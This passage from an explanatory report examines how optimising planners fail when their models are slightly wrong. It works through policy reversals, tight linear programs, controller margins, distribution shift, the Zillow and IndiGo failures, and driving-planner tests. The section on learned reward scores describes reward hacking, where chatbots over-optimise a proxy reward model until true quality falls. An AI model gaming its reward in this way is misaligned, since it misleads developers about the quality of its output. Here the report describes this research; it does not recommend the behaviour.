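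Confining the search to sensible policies does not remove the problem. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, and for the set of policies that choose one action almost every time. It does not cover a planner that picks from a short fixed list. Such a list may contain no reversed pair, but nobody has found a general condition that guarantees this.

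The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, and the two policies in it could differ in value by just a millionth. It does not establish how much a planner loses, or that the planner will select either policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two small examples in which the total reward can be at most 10. The largest reversal is 0.66 in the example where the model misplaces up to 81% of the next-state probability, but 4.35 in the one where it misplaces up to 64%.

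### How far ahead a model can be trusted

The simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, limits the size of the loss. It compares the value of one fixed policy in the model with its value in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the lemma's tightest form.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. The total can then be at most $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces when it predicts the next state, over all states and actions. If the model has the rewards right, the original lemma limits the difference between predicted and true value to $h(h-1)\delta$. Lobel and Parr's version is

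$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

With an error $\delta$ of 1% and an effective horizon of 11, the original limit is 1.1 and the new one is 1.0. At a horizon of 101, the original limit is 101, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 101 anyway, while the new one is 50.5. The original proof assumed that the model could misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even when no correctly placed probability remained. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the predicted and true distributions still overlapped.

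A planner that follows the policy with the highest value in its model can lose at most twice this limit compared with the truly best policy. The factor is two because the model's estimate could be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full limit.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the lemma around to ask how far ahead a planner can look before a serious reversal becomes possible. If the planner's owner doesn't mind reversals of up to $\varepsilon$, the longest safe effective horizon is

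$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Up to that horizon, no policy can beat another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and lose to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11. To plan about ten times as far with the same tolerance, the model's error would have to be a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%. If the tolerance instead stays at one-eleventh of the total reward, an error of 0.1% is enough.

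Some models reach this limit exactly. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a track. One of its two actions always keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of throwing it off for good, but the model swaps the two. A planner that follows the model therefore always takes the risky action. At an effective horizon of 11, this is worth 10, while always taking the safe action is worth 11, so the planner loses 1. At a horizon of 101, the values are 50.5 and 101, so it loses 50.5.

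Most models do better than this worst case. In the example where the largest reversal was 0.66, the formula allowed for 8.79. A bigger obstacle to using the safe horizon is that $\delta$ is the error in the worst state for the worst action, whereas developers usually measure average error on data similar to the training set. The Wall model did well on that kind of measurement, but its plans failed after only five predicted steps. The proofs also assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot that plans continuous movements from pictures. The formula is more useful for understanding how model error and planning distance trade off than for setting a planner's horizon.

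### The same curve in learned reward scores

Over-optimisation also occurs when the learned part of the planner is the objective. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. The proof about reversed pairs also applies when a learned reward replaces the learned world model.

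Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. It labelled the data for training smaller proxy models, and its score served as the true value of the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that they found the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or declined. KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started.

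Aouad and colleagues asked how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They model the task as picking the best answer from a set whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the chatbot may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

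where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to the question at hand. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may lower the true reward. The data term grows very slowly. If the gain follows the square root of $\log M$, doubling it takes the fourth power of the number of comparisons, or a trillion where a thousand had been enough before.

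To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large gold model. They used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth with the square root of $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than the exact formula.

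In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov measured the rise and fall during training. Their proxies were language models that judged short stories. A writing model produced two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more likely. A larger gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, compared versions of the writing model from different points in training and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. In one run the rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated version's story about 85% of the time.

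The size of the fall depended on the judge. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before their verdict agreed with the gold judge more often, on a fixed set of human-written stories, than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak. Those writing models also lost more afterwards, 130 points on average compared with 60. In a separate test, an earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. As with the Wall model's validation error, accuracy on a fixed dataset was a poor guide to how well the model would hold up when something optimised against it.

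No people rated these stories, and the gold judge has weaknesses. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the writing model began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare the two groups of writing models at their peaks, it favoured those trained by verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The ranking of the two kinds of judge may therefore not hold outside this set-up.

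More optimisation sometimes helps. Raychev and colleagues also varied how strongly training held the writing model near its starting point. The weakest restraint they tried gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest, because those runs were still on the rising part of the curve. The later decline also occurs without a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar deterioration in methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons.

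*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as a system selects the best of more and more answers. A developer who can measure true reward could then increase the number of answers and stop when the reward begins to fall. The stopping point may not carry over to another model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on language models of three sizes, trained without being constrained to stay close to their starting point. At similar KL divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimised, but those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

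## How removing slack makes a plan sensitive to small errors

A long search does harm when the model is badly wrong about some plans, but a plan can also fail when every number in the model is almost right and the solver finds the exact optimum. Spare stock, time and capacity usually add nothing to the objective, so an optimiser tends to use them up. The plan then only just meets its limits, and a small error in the wrong direction can push it past one.

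### Why the best plan sits at a corner

The effect is easiest to see in a linear program like the hospital's ordering problem. If a plan meets every constraint with room to spare, some change to the quantities improves the objective. Because the objective is a weighted sum, extending that change keeps improving it at the same rate, so only a constraint can stop the improvement. The planner can then move along that constraint, in a direction that doesn't make the objective worse, until it reaches another. With $n$ quantities, this process ends when $n$ independent constraints hold exactly, because together they leave only one possible plan. That plan is a corner of the set of allowed plans. Several plans can tie for best, but as long as a best value exists and no quantity can be negative, at least one of them is a corner.

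The hospital's order of (100, 0, 0, 0, 0) is a corner of this kind. It meets the need for 100 units exactly, and the amounts ordered from the other four suppliers are at their lower limit of zero.

A constraint that holds exactly at the chosen plan is called binding. It is harmless if its numbers are certain, as with the rule that nobody can order fewer than zero units. Measured or forecast numbers are different. Suppose the plan must satisfy $\sum_j a_j x_j \ge b$, and each true coefficient is $a_j(1+\xi_j)$, where the relative error $\xi_j$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. If the constraint is binding, the plan really delivers $b + \sum_j \xi_j a_j x_j$. When errors in both directions are equally likely, it falls short half the time. If ten such constraints bind and their errors are independent, all ten hold only about once in a thousand times. The largest possible shortfall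 in one constraint is

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |a_j x_j|.$$

The worst-case error in a constraint depends on the size of its individual terms, so it can be far larger than $b$ if large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Slack of the same size would rule out any violation, but adding it doesn't improve the objective in the nominal model.

Better data would not always help, because the same formula covers errors in carrying out the plan. Delivering 0.1% too little of quantity $x_j$ has the same effect on the constraint as overstating its coefficient by 0.1%.

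### A two per cent error in a raw material

In *Robust Linear Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a company that can make two drugs from the same active agent, which it extracts from either of two raw materials. The company has \$100,000 a month to spend and limited labour, equipment and storage. Its plan sets how much of each raw material to buy and how much of each drug to make. The optimal plan is to buy 438.8 kg of the second raw material and make 17,552 packs of the first drug, for a profit of \$8,820. Four constraints have no slack: the budget, the balance between the agent bought and the agent the packs need, and the requirements that the amounts of the first raw material and the second drug not fall below zero.

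Suppose the second raw material contains either 2% more of the agent than the model assumes or 2% less, with equal probability. If it contains more, the company still earns \$8,820, because it has already fixed its production and the extra agent is left over. If it contains less, the company can make only 17,201 packs. It has already paid for the raw material, so losing 2% of its output cuts its profit by about 22%, to \$6,889. The average over the two cases is \$7,854, or 11% below the prediction. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give \$6,929 and \$7,843, which don't quite match their own data, but the fall is still 11%.) Average profit falls even though the average error is zero, because the company earns nothing from surplus agent to offset the loss from a shortage.

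The optimiser chose the second raw material because a gram of the agent costs \$9,995 from it and \$10,000 from the first, a saving of 0.05%. But the first material's content varies by only 0.5%, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's protected plan, which has to work for any content within these ranges, switches to the first material. The table compares the protected plan with the nominal plan and with a plan, calculated here from the same data, that keeps the second material but allows for a 2% shortfall.

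| Plan | Raw material | Packs planned | Predicted profit | Profit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Second, 439 kg | 17,552 | \$8,820 | \$6,889 |
| Second material with a margin | Second, 440 kg | 17,243 | \$6,906 | \$6,906 |
| Protected | First, 878 kg | 17,467 | \$8,295 | \$8,295 |

Adding slack to the original plan barely improves its worst case. Nearly all the benefit comes from changing the raw material, so a manager who only trimmed the production target would have missed it. Robustness costs 6% of the predicted profit. The original plan still earns more in the good half of cases, but on average it earns \$441 less than the protected plan.

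### The NETLIB study

To find out how common such failures are, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs from industry and research. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) explains how they decided which coefficients were uncertain. They had no information about the data's accuracy, so they treated a coefficient as certain if it was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100 or belonged to an equality constraint. They treated the rest as uncertain because a number like 8.598819 probably describes a technical process and is accurate to three or four digits at most. They solved each problem with the printed data, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original plan still met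 its constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. (The MOSEK example gives the total as 94, but the study has 90.) Six of the 13 had violations of more than 100%, and the largest, in a problem called PILOT4, was 210,000% (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

Constraint 372 of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, shows how tiny errors can cause large percentage violations. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, one quantity adds 104,958 to the sum and seven others subtract a total of 104,935, which leaves 23.4, exactly the minimum. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all wrong by 0.1% in the worst direction, the sum falls by 105, or about 450% of the requirement.

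Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also tried random errors of up to 0.1%, since the coefficients are unlikely to all be wrong in the worst direction at once. In 1,000 trials, the plan violated the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of trials. They report an average violation of 125%. Judging by the printed coefficients, this average covers only the trials in which the constraint failed, and counting the others as zero would roughly halve it. Their 2002 survey puts the errors for this constraint at 0.01%, which must be a misprint, because errors that small could cause a violation of at most 45%. The 210,000% violation must therefore come from another constraint in PILOT4.

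Stating a shortfall as a percentage of the required amount can exaggerate the practical problem. In constraint 372, a shortfall of 105 is 4.5 times the requirement but only 0.1% of the largest quantity involved. If the constraint represents a material balance, a plant manager might be able to make up the difference with a small adjustment, or the adjustment might be expensive, as it was for the drug company. The NETLIB file doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

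Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed protected plans by requiring every constraint to hold for all errors up to a stated size. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. This is probably because these problems have many plans that score almost as well as the best one, just as the drug company had two raw materials at nearly the same price. The nominal optimiser chooses among these plans by tiny differences in score and doesn't account for how errors would affect each one.

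*Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, from the documentation of another solver, Gurobi, says that in most practical problems small changes in the input cause only small changes in the answer. This is compatible with the NETLIB study, because Gurobi compares the answers before and after solving the problem again with new data, whereas Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed the data but kept the old plan. The best achievable value may change very little when the old plan becomes impossible to carry out. Even on their stricter test, 77 of the 90 problems had no violation above 50%.

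Some of the sensitivity in the NETLIB collection also comes from how people formulated the problems. Ordóñez and Freund (2002), in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Numbers for Linear Optimization*, measured how small a change in the data would leave a problem with no workable plan or no finite best value. They found that 72% of the problems were ill-conditioned, so a minute change was enough. After a solver's routine pre-processing, which simplifies a problem before solving it, only 19% were. However, pre-processing doesn't restore slack to a binding constraint, so the drop doesn't show that the plans themselves would have survived small errors in the data.

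The finding that plans can be protected with little loss is harder to generalise than the finding that they are fragile. The protected plans allowed for errors of 0.1%, but forecasts of demand or travel time are often wrong by 10%. The study also introduced no errors into equality constraints, and adding slack cannot protect a plan when the coefficients of those constraints are uncertain.

### When protection costs more

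In another of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples, from their 2002 survey, protecting the solution against errors worsened the objective much more. They designed a radio antenna made of 40 concentric rings by choosing how strongly to amplify each ring. The combined signal had to stay between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions, and the objective was to minimise the strongest signal elsewhere. The optimal design reduced this stray signal to 0.018. But when they changed each ring's amplification at random by up to 0.1%, the stray signal rose to between 97 and 536 over 100 trials. Errors that small can have such an effect only if the rings' contributions add up to at least half a million before they cancel, which is the same mechanism as in PILOT4.

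One protected design guarded against the worst combination of errors and had a stray signal of 0.110. The other allowed for the fact that independent random errors rarely all point the same way, and had a stray signal of 0.065. Both are several times worse than 0.018 on paper, but no real antenna could have achieved 0.018 without near-perfect components. With errors of 2%, twenty times what the protected designs were designed for, their stray signals stayed below 0.12 and 0.08 respectively.

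### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Control engineers found a related problem in the 1970s. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller optimally holds a linear system near a target when random noise affects both the system and its sensors. It estimates the system's state from measurements and chooses corrections that minimise a weighted average of squared deviations and squared effort. Engineers already knew that if the controller can observe the state directly, the optimal design has a guaranteed margin. The system remains stable even if the corrections are too strong or too weak by a factor of two (6 decibels), or if they lag by up to a sixth of a cycle (60 degrees).

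*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that an LQG controller, which has to estimate the state, has no guaranteed stability margins.

Doyle proved this with a single counterexample, a standard problem with two state variables, one control signal and one measurement. The controlled system becomes unstable if the control signal's real effect exceeds its modelled effect by more than a factor of

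$$1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the penalty on deviations from the target and $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. With both set to 1, the controller can tolerate an effect about 6% stronger than modelled. With both set to 100, it can tolerate only 0.7%. Larger values make the margin as small as anyone likes, so no fixed margin can hold for all LQG controllers. Many individual LQG controllers still have comfortable margins, and an engineer can calculate the margin of a particular design before using it.

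For AI planners, this result shows that the best average performance under a model is no evidence of tolerance to errors in that model. The instability requires feedback, in which each correction responds to the effects of earlier ones, so a single purchase order can be wrong but not unstable in this sense. A policy that reorders stock every day and a robot that replans after each action both form feedback loops, but neither is an LQG controller, so Doyle's formula doesn't give their margins.

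### Robust to expected trouble, fragile to the rest

Planning for disturbances can itself create fragility. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1998) describes systems that design or evolution has tuned to work efficiently in an uncertain environment. These systems withstand the disturbances they were designed for, but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Carlson and Doyle demonstrated this in simple grid models that physicists use to study how fires and avalanches spread.

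The theory's original purpose was to explain power laws, in which the frequency of an event falls as a fixed power of its size, so very large events are rare but not negligible. *The power of design* (Newman, 2000), a commentary in *Nature*, lists several fields where power laws appear, including economics and demographics. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) restates the theory as a choice of where to put limited protective resources.

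Suppose a forester has 4 km of firebreak to divide between a northern district, where 90% of fires start, and a southern one, where 10% start. The area a fire burns is 1 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in its district. The best division is 3 km in the north and 1 km in the south, which gives an average loss of 0.9/3 + 0.1/1 = 0.4 per fire, compared with 0.5 for an even split. If the pattern reverses and 90% of fires start in the south, the optimised layout loses 0.93 per fire, while the even split still loses 0.5. Even when the forecast is right, the rare southern fires each burn three times the area of a northern one, because the south has less firebreak. With many districts, the same rule produces a power law.

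The theory applies to systems optimised against particular hazards. It doesn't fit the hospital's order or the nominal NETLIB plans, because their models contained no hazards, and they are fragile without being robust to anything in particular. It fits better where developers train a policy on simulated disturbances or protect a plan against a stated range of errors, because the optimiser can then save money by leaving the plan exposed to everything else. Grid models of forest fires can't show how much such a planner would lose.

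### IndiGo's rosters

The schedule of IndiGo, India's largest airline, collapsed in December 2025. New rules on pilots' rest and night flying had taken full effect on 1 November, and the airline did not have enough spare crew time to absorb them. Between 3 and 5 December the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed another 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers.

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, announced the findings of its inquiry in January 2026. It named over-optimisation of operations as one of the primary causes, along with poor preparation for the new rules, inadequate software support, and weaknesses in management and operational control. It found that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty time and left very little margin for recovery.

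A roster that uses nearly all the hours the rules allow has a binding constraint, so lowering the limit makes it unworkable, much as a weaker raw material did to the drug company's production plan. Unlike the drug company, which didn't know its raw material was weak, IndiGo knew the new limits in advance and could have planned for them. The findings don't separate the effect of thin margins from that of poor preparation, so they can't show how many cancellations a looser roster would have prevented. They are evidence about tightly optimised schedules and how they are managed, not about whether machine learning makes such schedules more or less fragile.

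## Shocks and lasting changes in the world

A safety margin protects a plan against errors of about the size its designer allowed for. When the world changes, the error can be many times larger, and even a plan with a sensible margin can fail.

Consider a kiosk in an office building that buys fresh sandwiches each morning and throws away any left over. Daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the owner accepts a 10% chance of running out. The order that meets this target is

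$$q = 100 + 1.28 \times 10 \approx 112.8.$$

Under the original demand distribution, this order is optimal, its stated risk is correct, and the kiosk turns away less than half a customer a day on average. If mean demand then rises to 140 with the same spread, the chance of running out becomes about 99.7%, and the kiosk turns away 27 customers a day.

How the owner should respond depends on whether the change will last. If demand reached 140 because of a one-day conference, it is best to leave the order unchanged. An owner who assumed the new level was permanent would order 152.8 sandwiches the next morning and throw away about 53. The owner can't tell from a single day's demand whether the change will last.

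Large changes are easy to notice, because demand would reach 140 on only about 3 days in 100,000 under the old conditions. A rise in the mean to 105 is much harder to spot, yet it more than doubles the chance of running out, to 22%. The owner would need about 36 days of records before the average was three standard errors above the old mean.

### When old data still helps

Suppose the kiosk forecasts demand from the number of people in the building, and about one in ten buys a sandwich. With $x$ for the inputs to a forecast and $y$ for the outcome, the old records come from a distribution that splits into two parts:

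$$p(x, y) = p(x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how often the building holds 1,000 people or 1,400, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how many sandwiches a given number of people buy. A change in either could raise demand to 140.

If a new tenant brings the building to 1,400 people and one in ten still buys, only $p(x)$ has changed. Researchers call this covariate shift. More old data helps if it includes days when the building was about that full. The planner can also weight each old record by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. If busy days made up 5% of the records but now make up half of all days, each busy record gets a weight of 10 and each quiet one about 0.5. If the building was never that full before, weighting doesn't help, and the forecast depends on assuming that one in ten will still buy.

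If the building still holds 1,000 people but a nearby canteen closes and 14% of them now buy from the kiosk, $p(y \mid x)$ has changed. More data from before the closure only gives a more precise estimate of the old buying rate, and pooling it with new data can do harm. Suppose the kiosk recalculates the mean and standard deviation every day from its last 90 days of demand. Thirty days after the rise, its chance of running out is down to 47%, and after 90 days it is back to 10%. With a 900-day history, the chance is still 99% after 30 days and over 94% after 90.

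These figures assume that the kiosk records everyone who wanted a sandwich. If it records only sales, then on a day when 140 people want one and the kiosk has 113, it records 113, and the forecast rises far too slowly. The run of sold-out days is still evidence of a change, but it improves the forecast only if the software uses it.

A planner can also try to detect the change and discard what it had learned before. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) combines a test for sudden jumps in demand with a method for relearning the target stock level after each jump. Its guarantees differ depending on whether unserved customers wait for the next delivery or go elsewhere.

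### When people respond to the plan

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. Economists had fitted these models to people's behaviour under past policies and assumed that people would behave the same way under new ones. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that the models describe. This objection, the Lucas critique, applies to any planner whose plan affects the people in its data.

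Suppose 1,000 drivers a day can choose between a main road, which takes $10 + x/100$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, and a side road that always takes 18. In the past about 200 drivers used the main road, so a navigation app has records of 12-minute trips. The app sends everyone to the main road, and the trip takes 20 minutes. If the app retrains on that day alone, it sends everyone to the side road, records that the main road is almost empty, and sends everyone back.

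The app could have predicted the problem from a few days with 500 or 900 drivers on the main road, which would have shown how travel time rises with traffic, but not from another thousand days with 200. A planner facing this problem needs records of different plans, because more records of the same plan add little.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general problem its current name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data responds weakly enough to the model and the training loss is suitably curved. At a stable point, retraining the model on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

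A stable point is not always a good one. If 800 drivers take the main road, both routes take 18 minutes, so a forecast of 18 minutes is correct and the app leaves it unchanged. Sending only 400 drivers that way would cut their trip to 14 minutes and the average over all drivers to 16.4. To find that split, the app has to model how its advice affects traffic.

Updating a planner after every decision doesn't remove this difficulty. Capitaine and colleagues' online method assumes that each round's costs are fixed before the planner acts, so it doesn't cover prices that move because of the current plan. They judge the planner by either static regret, which compares it with the best single forecasting model for the whole period, or dynamic regret, which compares it with the best model for each round. Static regret can be a lenient standard after a lasting change, because even the best single model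 may fit neither the old conditions nor the new ones.

### Zillow Offers

The best-known business failure of this kind is probably Zillow Offers, a service run by the American property website Zillow. It bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The plan was a set of purchase prices, which depended on forecasts of what each home would sell for some months later.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down its homes by about \$304 million because in the third quarter it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another \$240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow was still under contract to buy those homes, so changing its forecast could not undo all of its earlier decisions.

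Zillow Group's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives a pre-tax loss of \$881 million for the segment that contained the service. The segment's write-downs were \$408 million, less than half of that. The segment had also lost \$320 million in 2020, a larger share of its revenue (19%, compared with 15% in 2021). So overpaying for homes accounts for only part of the 2021 loss, and the business was unprofitable before its forecasts failed.

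Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed unpredictable house prices. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow had bought heavily just as the market peaked. For homes priced between \$250,000 and \$500,000, annual growth in the number sold reached 48% in May 2021 and then dropped to about 3%. These figures don't show that prices fell, but an algorithm trained on the boom could easily have overestimated further growth.

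An error of this kind affects every home bought in the same months. If 10,000 valuations each have an independent error with a standard deviation of \$20,000, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically out by about \$2 million. If all 10,000 are \$20,000 too high for the same reason, the total is out by \$200 million. Buying more homes therefore protects well against mistakes about individual houses but not against a mistake about the market.

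A second explanation is that sellers had information about their homes that the model lacked. Suppose the offers are right on average, with the same \$20,000 standard deviation, and every owner knows what the home is worth and accepts only offers above that. The accepted offers will then be about \$16,000 too high on average, even if market prices don't change. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the seller makes the selection. Zillow said its published estimates had a median error of 7.26% for homes not listed for sale, so owners could have had a more accurate idea of what their homes were worth. Testing this explanation would require the offer, the owner's answer and the resale price for each home, which company totals don't show.

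The third explanation is that managers decided to buy faster. Investors who are suing Zillow allege that it fell behind its competitors and launched a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. The judge summarised their complaint in a 2024 order, which Zillow Group (2026) included in a petition to the US Supreme Court. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%, and the number of homes bought more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down work, so unsold homes piled up. A backlog delays sales, so each forecast has to reach further ahead.

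These are allegations, and the trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026). If they are true, the increases could account for much of the overpayment. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The \$304 million write-down averages about \$31,000 per home bought, and 7% of Zillow's average selling price that year was about \$27,000. But 7% was the alleged maximum, so the average increase may have been much smaller.

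The explanations could also be connected. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports a further allegation that the algorithms had first underestimated how fast prices were rising, which caused Zillow to miss its buying target. On this account, managers raised offers to correct that error shortly before the market turned, which produced the opposite error. The forecasts were later too low again. Zillow Group reported smaller inventory losses than expected for the fourth quarter, and RISMedia (2022) quoted Barton as saying that homes were selling faster and for more than the company had projected.

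Human involvement also makes the case hard to classify as a failure of AI planning. Pricing analysts originally had a say in the offers. In February 2021, according to the court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow* (2022), Zillow launched a programme in some markets that made initial offers without a pricing expert. Managers set the growth targets and may have overridden the prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow gave the cost of capital as another reason for closing. The case is good evidence that a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars by committing quickly to purchases that all depend on the same forecast, but it leaves unclear how much of the loss came from the algorithm and whether human valuers would have done better in the same months.

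### Driving planners in unfamiliar cities

Controlled tests can separate causes that occur together in a business failure, because every planner faces the same change. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took five driving planners developed for nuPlan, a public driving dataset and simulator with data from North America and Singapore. They tested the planners, without retraining, on 1,182 scenes that drones had recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes had far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's, and some contained unfamiliar layouts such as parking lots.

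Three of the planners (PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner) learn by imitating human drivers, and PLUTO adds a layer of hand-written rules. CaRL uses reinforcement learning. The simple baseline, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules. It simulates possible paths along the lane and picks the one with the best score.

In a separate test on familiar roads, Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering that persisted for about half a second, as the effect of a gust of wind might. The table shows each planner's score out of 100 in the new cities and under the strongest of these disturbances, with its loss relative to its ordinary score.

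| Planner | Familiar roads | New cities | Loss | Familiar roads, disturbed controls | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 48% | 70.5 | 24% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 60% | 42.7 | 49% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 60% | 63.4 | 32% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 58% | 52.9 | 41% |
| CaRL (reinforcement) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 23% | 87.1 | 7% |

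Four of the planners score within 4 points of each other on familiar roads, so the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting how far apart they would be elsewhere. The rule-based planner lost less than the three imitators but much more than CaRL.

The planners failed in different ways, which the overall score does not show. In the new cities, PDM-Closed and CaRL each avoided causing a collision in 89% of scenes, compared with 79% for Diffusion Planner. But PDM-Closed covered only half the distance the human driver did, while CaRL covered 83%. PDM-Closed's rules mostly made it too cautious, which is a serious fault in a taxi service but less serious than causing a collision.

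Persistent errors did more damage than errors drawn afresh at each moment, even though, by their formula, they are only about half as large at any one time. Under the strongest fresh errors, PlanTF scored 52.0 and Diffusion Planner 63.4, about 10 points higher than in the table. Fresh errors tend to cancel out, but persistent ones keep pushing the car the same way until it reaches a position that is rare in the planner's training data of good driving. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and into oncoming traffic.

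Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL did well because reinforcement learning involves trying random actions, so its training included recovering from mistakes. They also note that its training reward closely matches the benchmark's score. This match can't be the whole explanation. PDM-Closed picks its paths with a similar scoring function, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), and it still lost nearly half its score. CaRL was also the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test, so its advantage could come from other features of its design.

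The size of the shift is hard to state exactly. Under nuPlan's usual safety thresholds, the human drivers' recorded trips scored only about 65 in the new cities, so Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several thresholds, which raised the human score to 91. Scoring was therefore more lenient in the new cities than in the familiar ones, and the true losses may be larger. Road layouts, the density of people and local driving habits also changed together in the new scenes, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

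In these tests, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. Canevaro and colleagues also ran a version in which simulated cars respond to the planner by simple rules. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 37 to 63, while CaRL's fell to 70. The score for the recorded human driving fell to 72, largely because the simulated cars produced collisions that had never happened, so this version is not clearly more realistic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-following traffic with more realistic traffic on nuPlan's own roads, and the rule-based planners' scores fell. Part of their usual success may come from the surrounding traffic being predictable.

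In other tests, simple rules also held up better than imitation. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilt road-work zones from dashcam videos and found that PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, while the version of PLUTO with added rules did best. It included no planner trained by reinforcement learning. On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-made difficult scenes, *FlowDrive* (2025) reports scores of 41 for PDM-Closed and 25 for Diffusion Planner, which are 56% and 73% below their scores on familiar roads.

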